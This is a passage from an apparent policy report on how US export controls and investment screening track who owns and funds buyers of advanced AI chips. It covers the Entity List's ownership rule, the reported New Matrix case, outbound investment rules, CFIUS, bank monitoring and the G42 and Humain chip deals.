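Suppose that two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of a server distributor, and an unlisted investor owns the other half. The distributor meets the 50% threshold under the Affiliates Rule because the rule adds the listed companies' stakes together, whether or not they cooperate. The EU takes the same view of its own listed persons, according to DLA Piper (2024). If the smaller listed owner sold one percentage point to an unlisted buyer, the total would fall to 49% and the distributor would no longer meet the threshold.

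A buyer's owners may face different restrictions. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Company A owns 35% of a firm and Company B owns 15%. Licence applications for Company A face a presumption of denial, while those for Company B get case-by-case review. BIS would apply the presumption of denial to the firm, even if the two stakes were swapped.

Suppose a listed company owns 60% of B, and B owns 50% of C. BIS and OFAC both treat C as restricted. B is restricted because a listed company owns at least half of it, and all of B's 50% stake in C then counts as a restricted holding. Neither agency multiplies the stakes, which would give the listed company's economic interest in C of 30% (0.60 × 0.50).

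The restriction can pass down a long chain of subsidiaries this way. If each of five subsidiaries were half-owned by the company above it, the last would still be restricted, although the listed company's economic interest in it would be only about 3% (0.5^5). But if the listed company owned 40% of B, and B owned all of C, neither B nor C would meet the test, even though the listed company's economic interest in C would be 40%. The method makes sense as a test of control, since a company with half of B can usually influence how B votes its shares in C, but it would be a poor measure of who receives the profits.

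The third buyer has one listed shareholder with 49% and the right to appoint most of the directors. It passes OFAC's 50% rule and the Affiliates Rule but fails the EU's test, which, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, includes the power to appoint or remove a majority of the board as a criterion of control. BIS treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag that the seller must look into, and the committee that runs the Entity List can add the company by name. Adding it requires a majority vote of officials from several departments and a published rule, while owners can reduce a 51% stake to 49% by signing a contract.

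When the Affiliates Rule is in force, the seller must correctly add up the stakes that listed parties hold in the buyer. BIS can hold an exporter liable even if the exporter did not know about a listed owner. According to National Law Review, if an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of the buyer but can't establish how much, it must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exception before it ships. The rule applies only to foreign buyers, so it does not cover a company incorporated in the United States, even if a listed party owns all the shares. That company would still need any licence required for its own exports.

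BIS expected the main parts of the rule to bring in only about 205 extra licence applications a year, which is few for a test that covers the subsidiaries of every listed company. Exporters would probably turn away most doubtful buyers without asking BIS, in which case BIS would learn little about who those buyers were.

### State influence that a percentage misses

The ownership tests count only the stakes of listed parties. The Chinese state is not on the Entity List, so a company that it wholly owns passes the Affiliates Rule unless the state holds it through a listed company. Even if BIS counted state shareholdings, it would miss much of the state's influence, because the state can influence a company without owning half of it.

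Government guidance funds invest public money alongside private investors to steer capital towards favoured industries. A central fund, a provincial fund and a city fund might each hold 8% of a chip start-up. All three answer to some level of government, but the share register would show three small investors with unrelated names. Together they would hold only 24%.

A golden share is a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main operating company in China and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A test based on percentage ownership would give that stake almost no weight. The appointed director can't outvote the other two, but he sees the board's papers and can tell them what the government wants.

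The Communist Party can influence a Chinese company without owning shares in it. Company law requires companies to provide for party activities, and the party's rules call for a branch wherever there are at least three party members. In a state-owned company, the party committee usually discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it may do little more than organise political study, and outsiders can rarely tell how much say it has.

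State banks can also influence a company through loans. A developer that needs a state-owned bank to renew its financing each year may be more anxious to please the government than one that is 10% owned by a state guidance fund. The debt appears in the company's accounts, if it publishes them, but not in its shareholder register.

Some supporters of tighter controls conclude that ownership matters little in China. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company that refused would have no independent court to protect it. On this view, a private carmaker with H200s is as much within the state's reach as a state-owned laboratory. The headquarters test fits this reasoning because it covers private and state-owned companies alike.

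If this argument is right and every Chinese company is equally reachable, officials gain nothing from vetting one against another. The only useful licence conditions are then those that don't depend on the buyer, such as the limits on the number of chips and their performance. The January 2026 rule is based on the opposite assumption, because it requires officials to separate acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones.

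The argument is stronger about what Beijing could do in a crisis than about what it does day to day. A government that can commandeer any company's computers will not bother with most of them, and a firm that already works for the military is much more likely than other firms to share its chips without an order. Ownership checks can therefore help officials rank the risks, but they cannot guarantee that a buyer with no state shareholder would refuse a demand from the state. A licence that relies on such a refusal is weak however carefully BIS vets the owners.

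### Where ownership data come from

Most checks start with a company register, which records the legal owners of shares. If the owner is another company, the investigator looks up that company's owners, possibly in another country, and continues until they find a person, a government or a register that does not publish shareholders. Searches often end in the British Virgin Islands for this last reason. Chinese registers are fairly informative about small private companies but less so about companies with many shareholders. An owner can also ask a friend or relative to hold the shares, in which case the register lists that person instead.

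A beneficial-ownership register is meant to get past such arrangements by naming the people who ultimately own or control a company. The United States began to build one in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company created in the United States, including foreign-owned ones. The exemption cut the number of companies that must report from more than 30 million to roughly 12,000, all of them foreign companies registered to do business in an American state. The change took information away from officials but not from exporters, who never had access to the register.

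The narrowing of the reporting requirement matters for chips because buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries with new licence requirements are exempt if they have an American parent. A seller that relies on the exemption has to establish who the parent is. BIS cannot check the answer for a Delaware company against the federal ownership register, because the company no longer has to report its owners.

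Other countries have kept their registers, though access varies. Britain's is public. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to member states' registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. Singapore collects the information for its own authorities. China has required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the central bank since November 2024 but does not publish the information. American officials would have to ask Beijing for it, and Beijing has little reason to help them.

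Even a complete register would not fit the 50% test well. Many registers record only people who own more than 25%. In the example of two listed owners with 30% and 20%, such a register could miss the smaller one, and an exporter that relied on it would count 30% instead of 50% and ship. These registers also record people, while most names on the Entity List are companies, and a state-owned company may have no human owner to record.

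Commercial databases combine the registers. Qichacha republishes Chinese corporate records, and WireScreen, an American service, maps the links between Chinese companies and their owners. BIS told exporters that such vendors already do the 50% ownership analysis for OFAC's rules. The law firm Parker Poe objects in *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) that no commercial tool adds up stakes held by parties on different lists. It also warns that European data-protection law and China's law against foreign sanctions may prohibit companies from collecting the data.

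The first objection is minor when a compliance officer can add up a handful of stakes by hand, but it is serious for a distributor with thousands of customers. The legal objection is harder to work around in China, where an employee who gathers ownership records to help enforce American sanctions takes a personal risk. European law protects information about people, so it should interfere less with checks on corporate shareholders.

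### New Matrix and the other approved companies

In November 2026 the New York Times investigated companies that BIS had approved to buy or handle H200s, using Chinese corporate records, commercial databases and visits to the companies' addresses. The Business Times carried the report as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). One of them, New Matrix, was less than a year and a half old when BIS cleared it to assemble the chips into servers. Its registered address at the time was a compound outside Beijing where thousands of other firms were registered on paper. In the autumn it changed its address to an office in an industrial park. Reporters found the office empty, with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

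Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm, and its founder, Li Bin. BIS had put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024 for helping the Chinese government acquire strategically sensitive chip companies. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

None of the American tests would necessarily have stopped the approval. New Matrix was not on a list. The Affiliates Rule was suspended, and it might not have applied anyway. The same owners reportedly appear in both companies' records, but that doesn't show that Wise Road holds 50% of New Matrix. The headquarters test had already triggered the licence requirement. A control test might have covered the company, but only if investigators could prove that Wise Road or Li was giving the instructions. The officials who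 reviewed the application therefore had to notice the connection and decide what it meant.

The other companies have similar ties:

- Maginfra, another new company approved to assemble servers, shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List. Its office also looked deserted when a reporter visited in September.
- Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology operates partly from a data centre owned by Range, a cloud company that has sold services to military contractors. Several of Yindun's executives are relatives of Range's founder. A company on the Entity List owns part of a Range subsidiary, but a stake there would not count towards the ownership of Yindun.
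- Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the Chinese military.

Family, staff, patents and premises are good evidence of a working relationship, and none of them adds a single point to a shareholding.

A spokesman for BIS replied that it carefully reviews every application for national-security risks, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). He said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures show enforcement activity, but they don't explain how New Matrix passed. John Rizzo, a spokesman for Nvidia, argued that China's armed forces would be foolish to rely on American products, and that Beijing was holding down imports of the H200. He is right about the import volumes, but tenders that Reuters found show that bodies affiliated with the military had been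 trying to buy the chips. New Matrix, Maginfra, Yindun and Jiatang did not respond to the newspaper.

The findings don't prove that any of the companies diverted a chip, and no government body has ruled on them. Chinese start-ups often register at an address they don't use, and a company that arranges assembly might do the work in someone else's factory. But New Matrix and Maginfra were supposed to handle the chips before they reached the final buyer, and the security and customer-check conditions in the January rule apply to the final buyer. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House, said she had "a tonne of concerns" about whether Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure licensees followed their terms.

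An official could have learned most of this before approving the licences. The corporate records were available through Qichacha and WireScreen, and a visit would have shown whether anyone worked at the address. A reporter can walk into an industrial park and ask at reception, but an American export control officer has to wait for China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visit.

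## Following investment and payments

A shareholder register lists a company's owners, but not what they paid, what rights they received or what the company did with the money. Records of investments and payments provide some of this information. The US Treasury Department monitors American investment in Chinese technology companies, and it chairs the committee that screens foreign investment in American companies. Payments for chips go through banks, which have duties under BIS's export rules.

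### American money in Chinese AI companies

The Outbound Investment Security Program, which took effect on 2 January 2025, covers American investment in companies linked to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) explains that the programme partly targets the help that comes with American capital, such as management advice and access to networks.

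Investors decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or outside the rules, without applying for permission. They can go ahead with a reportable deal but must notify Treasury within 30 days of completing it. If they learn only afterwards that the deal was reportable, they have 30 days from then, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. As with OFAC's general licences, officials rely on people to classify their own transactions correctly.

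The duty to report deals falls on US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, on companies organised under US law, and on anyone in the United States. They must also report deals made by foreign entities they control. Legal 500's *Treasury Announces First Outbound Investment Security Program Penalty For Failure To Notify* (2026) explains that an American company controls a foreign entity if it has more than half the votes, is its general partner or managing member, or, where the entity is a fund, is its investment adviser. A Shanghai fund with only Chinese investors is therefore covered if an American firm is its investment adviser.

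For AI, the rules depend on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computation went into training it. Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions* puts the threshold for a ban at 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for a system trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the threshold for reporting at 10^23. Treasury proposed dropping these distinctions in October 2026, and the last column shows the effect of that proposal.

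| What the Chinese company develops | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| A system intended for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Investment banned | Investment banned |
| A system trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| A system trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^24 operations | Banned | Banned |
| A system trained with more than 10^23 operations | Report to Treasury | Banned |
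| A system intended to control robots or for certain cybersecurity tasks | Report to Treasury | Banned |
| Any other AI system | No duty | Banned |

These thresholds measure total work, whereas TPP measures speed, so a small cluster can reach them by running for longer. At full speed, an H200 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour and would need 2.8 million hours to reach 10^25. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third of that speed, so they would need more than 8 million chip-hours. At that rate, DeepSeek's 2.8 million hours of training on H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast, would come to roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. Based only on the computing power used for that model, an American could have invested in DeepSeek, provided they notified Treasury.

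The reporting threshold is much easier to cross. At the same efficiency, a cluster of 760 H200s, the number that triggers the remote access rule, would pass 10^23 operations in under five days but would need about 15 months to reach 10^25.

An investor can't measure any of this from outside, because the training logs belong to the developer or its cloud provider. The investor has to ask, and the developer may give vague or false answers. The rules require a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and an investor that doesn't make one can be treated as though it had reason to know the facts. The test applies to the company's activities and known plans at the time of the deal, so a start-up that is below the threshold then can generally exceed it later without anyone filing a new report, unless the American investor puts in more money.

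### About 100 reports and one penalty

The US outbound investment programme received about 100 notifications in its first 21 months, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. Treasury does not publish the notifications. The small number could mean that Americans had largely stopped investing in Chinese chip and AI companies, or that many investors failed to report.

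Treasury has also looked for unreported deals. According to Mondaq's *Outbound Enforcement Has Started Treasury Contacting US Investors*, by May 2025 it was questioning American investors, including Benchmark, a venture firm that had backed the Chinese-founded start-up Manus. Manus makes an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. The agent ran on models that other companies had trained, so a threshold for training is hard to apply to companies like Manus.

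The first penalty concerned a much smaller deal. On 19 April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the investment. Treasury imposed a $200,000 penalty in July 2026 and announced it in October. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that nothing in the announcement suggests the investment itself was banned.

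The penalty was more than twice the investment but a little over half the maximum. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives the maximum as the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. Treasury said it found the deal through "regular and ongoing compliance and market monitoring efforts" but did not explain them. A new shareholder in a private Chinese company normally appears in the company register, so an official or a data vendor might have found Amidi's fund there. The case is good evidence that Treasury can spot a small investment made under the investor's own name, but weak evidence that it could find a banned investment that the parties had tried to hide.

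### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

Until December 2025 the programme rested on an executive order, which any president could have withdrawn. Congress put it into law with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the annual defence bill enacted on 18 December. The act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the technologies covered and extends the programme beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuela under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". However, Mondaq's *COINS Act Codifies And Expands Outbound Investment Rules* points out that sanctions already stop most American investment there.

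Two other provisions matter more for monitoring. Treasury must set up a programme to identify deals that investors did not report, and the act provides $150 million a year for two years, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Outbound Investment Goes Hypersonic* (2025). At the present rate of about 57 notifications a year, that is more than $2.5 million per notification, so Treasury should have plenty of money left to look for unreported deals.

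Congress left the technical thresholds to Treasury, which released proposed rules on 22 October 2026, with comments due by 7 December. Treasury must issue final rules by 13 March 2027. The current thresholds apply until those rules take effect, and will continue to govern deals made before then.

The proposal would ban covered American investment in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's power or purpose. Treasury argued that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Its definition of an AI system includes robots and the software that turns a model into an agent. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model would count as a developer, so the threshold would no longer matter for a firm like Manus. The proposal exempts companies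 that only use an off-the-shelf system internally and for non-commercial purposes.

A flat ban is easier to enforce in one respect, because officials would no longer have to work out how many operations were used to train a model. But Treasury would lose its reports on permitted AI investments, through which it learns about companies that are still too small to attract much attention. Under the proposal, Amidi's fund could not have bought its stake in Noematrix. A new exemption for deals under $50,000 would not help smaller investors in AI, because it applies only to reportable deals and AI deals would no longer be reportable.

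Treasury would also get information from investors and the public. Investors could ask for confidential feedback on a signed deal before completing it and would have to keep their records for ten years, while members of the public could submit evidence about a foreign company, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If Treasury had given an investor information about a target, officials could also consider whether the investor had taken it into account. Treasury does not plan to publish a list of covered companies for now. A list would save honest investors much work, but new firms could escape it as easily as they escape the Entity List.

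The biggest gap is in the exceptions. The current rules exempt publicly traded shares, and the proposal would too. An American fund can buy Alibaba shares in New York without telling Treasury, even though Alibaba trains some of China's best-known models. Under the proposal, limited partners, who supply money to a fund but don't run it, could also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund, or more if the fund gave a binding assurance that it would not use their capital for covered deals. These exceptions don't apply if the investor gets governance rights beyond the usual protections for minority shareholders. This condition reflects the programme's concern with advice and contacts, but money invested under the exceptions still reaches the developer.

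### Foreign money in American companies

A restricted developer might also want to invest in the United States, for example by buying a stake in a start-up with useful models or data. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of several departments, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. It can clear a deal, recommend that the president block it, or approve it on conditions that the parties accept in a national security agreement.

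A US government agreement with a foreign owner might bar the owner from seeing customers' data, reserve certain jobs for US citizens, or require a government-approved security officer. One or more departments then monitor compliance by reading the company's reports, questioning its staff, visiting its premises and sometimes requiring an outside audit at the company's expense. American officials have far more power over such a company than over a chip buyer in Shenzhen, because the business is in the United States.

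Even so, visits are infrequent. CFIUS officials made a little over 40 site visits in 2023 and were monitoring about 250 agreements at the end of that year. If they spread the visits evenly, each company would get one about every six years. They presumably visit the riskiest companies more often and rely on reports and auditors for the others.

CFIUS penalties have grown. In one case CFIUS describes, the parties failed to transfer sensitive assets properly when an acquisition closed, so the foreign buyer might have gained access to them. The buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary holding the assets and to pay $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive if the parties fixed the problem. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty against the phone company T-Mobile over unauthorised access to data and its failure to report some incidents promptly. A small company that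 missed its deadline for removing a foreign owner paid $200,000 in 2023, according to Weil's *CFIUS Locked and Loaded But What Lies Ahead for CFIUS Enforcement Activity*.

The maximum CFIUS penalty used to be $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Since 26 December 2024 it has been the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction and the value of the foreign investor's stake, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. CFIUS can now also penalise false statements that companies make while it is monitoring them. Previously, it could penalise a company for lying in its application, but not always for lying about whether it had kept its promises.

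The Trump administration's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 called for agreements based on concrete steps that a company can finish within a set time, in place of open-ended obligations. Officials can check a one-off step, such as selling a subsidiary, and then stop monitoring. That does not address a continuing risk, such as a foreign shareholder who might ask an engineer for model weights three years later. In February 2026 Treasury asked for comments on a Known Investor Program, which is meant to speed up reviews by gathering information from frequent investors before they file. Gulf state funds, whose American investments Washington has linked to chip licences, have much to gain from faster reviews.

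Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires approval before an investor takes more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. The government publishes a summary of each order that imposes conditions, so competitors and journalists know the conditions and can notice a breach, while CFIUS agreements are confidential. In the European Union, member states make the screening decisions and share information with each other and with the European Commission. Negotiators agreed in December 2025 on a revision that would make every member state screen investments in the most sensitive technologies. On outbound investment, the Commission has only asked governments to review the investments their companies have made in chips, AI and quantum technology since 2021.

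All these systems depend on someone recognising the investor. In 2016 GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture firm with an interest in AI and robotics, raised $20 million from the Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov. His nephew arranged the transfer through a Guernsey partnership to a Delaware entity called Heritage Trust. OFAC sanctioned Kerimov in April 2018, but GVA kept managing the stake. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Imposes Largest-Ever Penalty On Nonbank Financial Institution*, lawyers wrongly advised GVA that Kerimov's interest in the Guernsey partnership was no more than 50%, but also warned it against any sale that involved him, even indirectly.

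In April 2021, three years after it sanctioned Kerimov, OFAC learned that someone was about to transfer shares in an American company. It traced the shares to Heritage Trust, which held assets worth more than $1 billion, and froze them in 2022, according to Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Hits Venture Capital Firm With Maximum Penalty For Russia Sanctions Violations* (2025). The venture capital firm, GVA, took more than two years to answer OFAC's subpoena in full, and in June 2025 it received the maximum penalty, about $216 million. Officials have few chances to notice an investor who only holds shares, and if Kerimov had waited to sell, OFAC might not have found his investment.

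### What a bank sees

Suppose a company in Singapore sends $2.4 million to a server builder in Taiwan. The payment message gives both names, their banks and account numbers, the amount, the date and perhaps a line such as "invoice 1182, equipment". The money would have bought eight H200 servers at the grey-market price of late 2025, or 300 ordinary servers at $8,000 each. The bank can't tell which from the message. It would learn more if it had issued a letter of credit, under which a bank pays the seller when the seller presents documents such as the invoice and the shipping papers. But most companies that trade regularly pay each other directly, and even with a letter of credit the bank sees only the seller's description of the goods.

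US export rules apply to banks. Under General Prohibition Ten, nobody may finance or otherwise service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The test of knowledge is the same for a bank as for a chip seller. A bank can therefore break the law by lending a distributor the money to buy servers after learning that they will go from Malaysia to a blacklisted buyer in China.

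In October 2024 BIS advised banks to check customers against its lists when they open an account and regularly afterwards, and to ask customers who trade in controlled goods about their own compliance. It expects banks to check the names in cross-border payments against some of its lists as the payments happen, but otherwise to review payments afterwards. Warning signs include a customer who won't identify the final user, an address shared with a company on the Entity List, and a payment due from a country of concern that is rerouted through another country at the last minute. Banks can report suspicions to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which since 2023 has had a keyword for export control evasion so that investigators can find the relevant reports.

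Banks are better at spotting patterns in payments than at identifying the goods being bought. If a new distributor receives $30 million from a trading company in Hong Kong and sends $29 million to a server builder the next day, its bank has good reason to ask who the real buyer is. The server builder sees only the second payment.

A bank can also help detect a company that stays below the remote access rule's threshold by renting 700 H200s from each of five unrelated clouds. If the company pays all five from a single account, its bank has a record of every provider. At an invented price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the payments would total about $6.4 million a month. But the bank wouldn't know whether the money paid for AI chips or storage, and it would have to know about the rule to see why the total mattered. A Chinese company's main bank is also likely to be Chinese. American banks would see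 the payments only if they passed through the United States, as dollar payments between foreign banks usually do, and not if the customer paid in yuan.

### Holding the money until someone has checked

Sellers and governments can also make payment depend on evidence. In an escrow arrangement, the buyer pays a third party, usually a bank, which releases the money when the seller meets agreed conditions. A government could write this into a licence. The buyer of 1,000 H200s would deposit the price, and the bank would pay the distributor only after it received the laboratory certificate and an inspector's confirmation that the chips were running at the declared address. This would give the distributor a strong reason to make sure the inspection happened. The January 2026 rule on the H200 has no such payment condition.

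A sanctioned party owns the money in a restricted account but can spend it only on approved purposes. Iran's frozen oil revenue is the best-known case. A government might let foreign customers pay a sanctioned AI developer through such an account, and let the developer spend the balance on salaries and electricity but not on chips. The bank would check each invoice before paying it and report the balance to officials. If the developer broke its conditions, officials could stop the next payment, whereas they can't stop a shipment of chips that has already arrived.

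Both tools are only as reliable as the documents behind them, and restricted accounts can also free up a developer's other money. If a developer was already going to spend $100 million on salaries, paying them from the restricted account frees $100 million elsewhere for chips. Officials have no control over that money, even if they track every dollar in the restricted account. The restriction works only if the developer is short of other money or the same officials can see its other accounts.

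### What investors know that chip sellers don't

Chip records begin with an order, but investors often learn of a developer's plans earlier, because a company seeking $500 million has to explain how it will use the money. The documents for a funding round may include forecasts of spending on computing power, contracts with cloud providers, a list of major customers and any special rights of earlier shareholders. An official reading them might discover facts that would not appear on a server builder's invoice, such as the developer's plan to rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia next year or its largest customer's sales to the military.

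An official tracing an investment first needs the documents. A notification to Treasury covers the value of the deal, the size of the stake, any board seats and the technology involved, and Treasury can ask follow-up questions or use its subpoena power. It can't require this information for a funding round in which all the investors are Chinese or Singaporean, so a developer that raises its money from a Chinese city's guidance fund may never appear in Treasury's files.

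Developers can also pay for computing power without selling shares. Ordinary loans fall outside the outbound programme, so a lender has no duty to report one to Treasury, however much it learns about the business. A leasing company could instead buy 1,000 chips in its own name and rent them to the developer for three years. The only American record might then be the export licence, if the chips needed one.

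Revenue-sharing agreements are harder to classify. Suppose an American firm gives a developer $10 million in return for 5% of the developer's sales until the firm has received $15 million. The current rules cover debt that carries rights typical of shares, such as an interest in the borrower's profits or a seat on its board. A share of sales isn't a share of profits, so the firm could argue that it had made an expensive loan. Treasury could answer that the firm is effectively an investor because its repayment depends on the developer's growth.

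Many Chinese technology companies raise foreign money through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which may control the business in China by contract without owning its shares. The proposed rules would cover a holding company that has such ties to Chinese businesses and depends on them for more than half of its revenue, its net income, its capital spending or its operating costs. A holding company that earned 70% of its revenue in Europe but had 55% of its operating costs in Shanghai would be covered. If it moved some of its research staff to Singapore and its Shanghai costs fell to 45%, it might no longer be covered, provided it stayed below half on the other measures and did not count as Chinese for some other reason. The investor would need the group's accounts to check, and start-ups often don't have audited ones.

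## State-owned buyers and investors

The United States approves AI chips for Gulf companies that belong to governments or answer to them, and those governments invest heavily in American AI. The United Arab Emirates has G42, its flagship AI company, and MGX, a state-backed investment fund in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia has Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. American officials have negotiated chip exports and investment together, so they have investment promises to monitor as well as the chips.

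G42 has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Percentage tests of ownership add little here because it is already known who controls the buyer. Officials need to know whether a government will enforce conditions against its own company.

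### Microsoft's investment in G42

G42 used to work with Chinese companies, often on AI research, but Fortune (2023) reported in December that G42 was turning away from them. In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024).

G42 and Microsoft also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft (2024) says they developed in close consultation with both governments. It sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. Despite the agreement's name, the governments are not parties to it, so Washington depends largely on Microsoft to notice and report breaches. With a board seat and shared infrastructure, Microsoft can see far more of G42 than an export control officer could.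 But it also has $1.5 billion at stake, which gives it reasons not to investigate thoroughly.

The White House liked Microsoft's investment in G42 because it got Huawei out of the company, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024). Removing equipment is one of the easier promises to check because an engineer can inspect the racks. But this promise covers only G42, and CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* urged American officials to ask what the Emirati government was doing to separate its other technology companies from China.

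### From the May 2025 agreements to deliveries

President Trump announced agreements with both countries in May 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under the UAE framework, and American companies would operate the data centres. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power. The two governments promised to work together to improve customer checks. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) gave them 30 days to set up a working group to monitor progress.

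In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the quantity as the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GB300 chips. The wording could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them, but Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reported 35,000 for Humain alone. "Equivalent" suggests that the companies could buy a different number if they chose another model.

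A quota that size makes customer checks demanding, because fewer than 380 Blackwell chips, about 1% of 35,000, reach the threshold in BIS's remote access rule. Either company could cross it by renting a small part of one site to a Chinese customer.

Little public information is available about deliveries. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, but did not say how many (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026). In October Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts of computing capacity, or about 27,000 chips, with the first 6,000 due from the fourth quarter (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). It isn't clear whether those chips count towards the 35,000.

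On 10 July 2026, BIS relaxed its controls much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets G42 and its cloud division, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep the exemption. The rule also exempts UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. BIS intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. The rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, so BIS still sees Humain's orders before the chips are shipped.

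BIS expected the UAE rule to save about 50 licence applications a year, for all kinds of goods, and $950 in paperwork. Those savings are tiny compared with the value of the chips involved, and BIS loses the information the applications would have contained. But the approvals don't override BIS's controls on particular uses and users, an important check that now includes the remote access rule, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) shows. G42's suppliers therefore still have to ask who its customers are.

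### Which conditions are public

Officials have announced most of the conditions but published few of the details.

| Condition | What is public | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| No Huawei equipment at G42 | American officials' account | G42 and Microsoft |
| Security and reporting duties for the chips approved in 2025 | That the duties exist | BIS |
| American operators at the Abu Dhabi campus | The promise | The operators and both governments |
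| Computing power only for American clouds and approved providers | The promise | G42, the operators and both governments |
| American data centres to match those in the UAE | The promise, without a method of counting | Both governments |

The Commerce Department called the duties attached to the November 2025 approvals "rigorous" but gave no details. It said that BIS, which keeps an export control officer in the UAE, would monitor compliance. The July 2026 rule sets no comparable security or reporting duties for chips that G42 buys without a licence. The earlier duties may continue under private agreements, but outsiders can't tell.

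Most of the available detail comes from the Emirati side. G42 says its "Regulated Technology Environment" includes staff screening, access controls and continuous logging. In an announcement carried by TradeArabia, it said the system had been approved under Commerce Department guidelines. Al Otaiba promised regular audits and third-party validation in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 bars Chinese nationals from working in its data centres and monitors computing use for signs that a customer is training a worryingly large model.

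G42 is also testing the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as letting American partners see American chips in the UAE in real time, with cryptographic tracking of every workload. This could reveal what a chip does between inspections, which a location check cannot. But a record that links a job to a customer is only as reliable as the check on who owns that customer, and G42 would presumably do much of that checking. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the system and called it voluntary. If so, G42 could stop using it without breaking a licence.

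The requirement for American operators is probably the strongest safeguard. A company such as Oracle or Microsoft keeps its own billing records and answers to American courts, so investigators don't have to rely on G42. There may be no independent records for chips that Core42 runs for its own customers.

War can also make chips harder to account for. In March 2026 strikes damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of them, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Nobody has suggested that chips went missing there, but a dishonest operator could report a diverted server as destroyed, and an inspector would need the wreckage or a list of serial numbers to disprove it.

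### Investment as a condition

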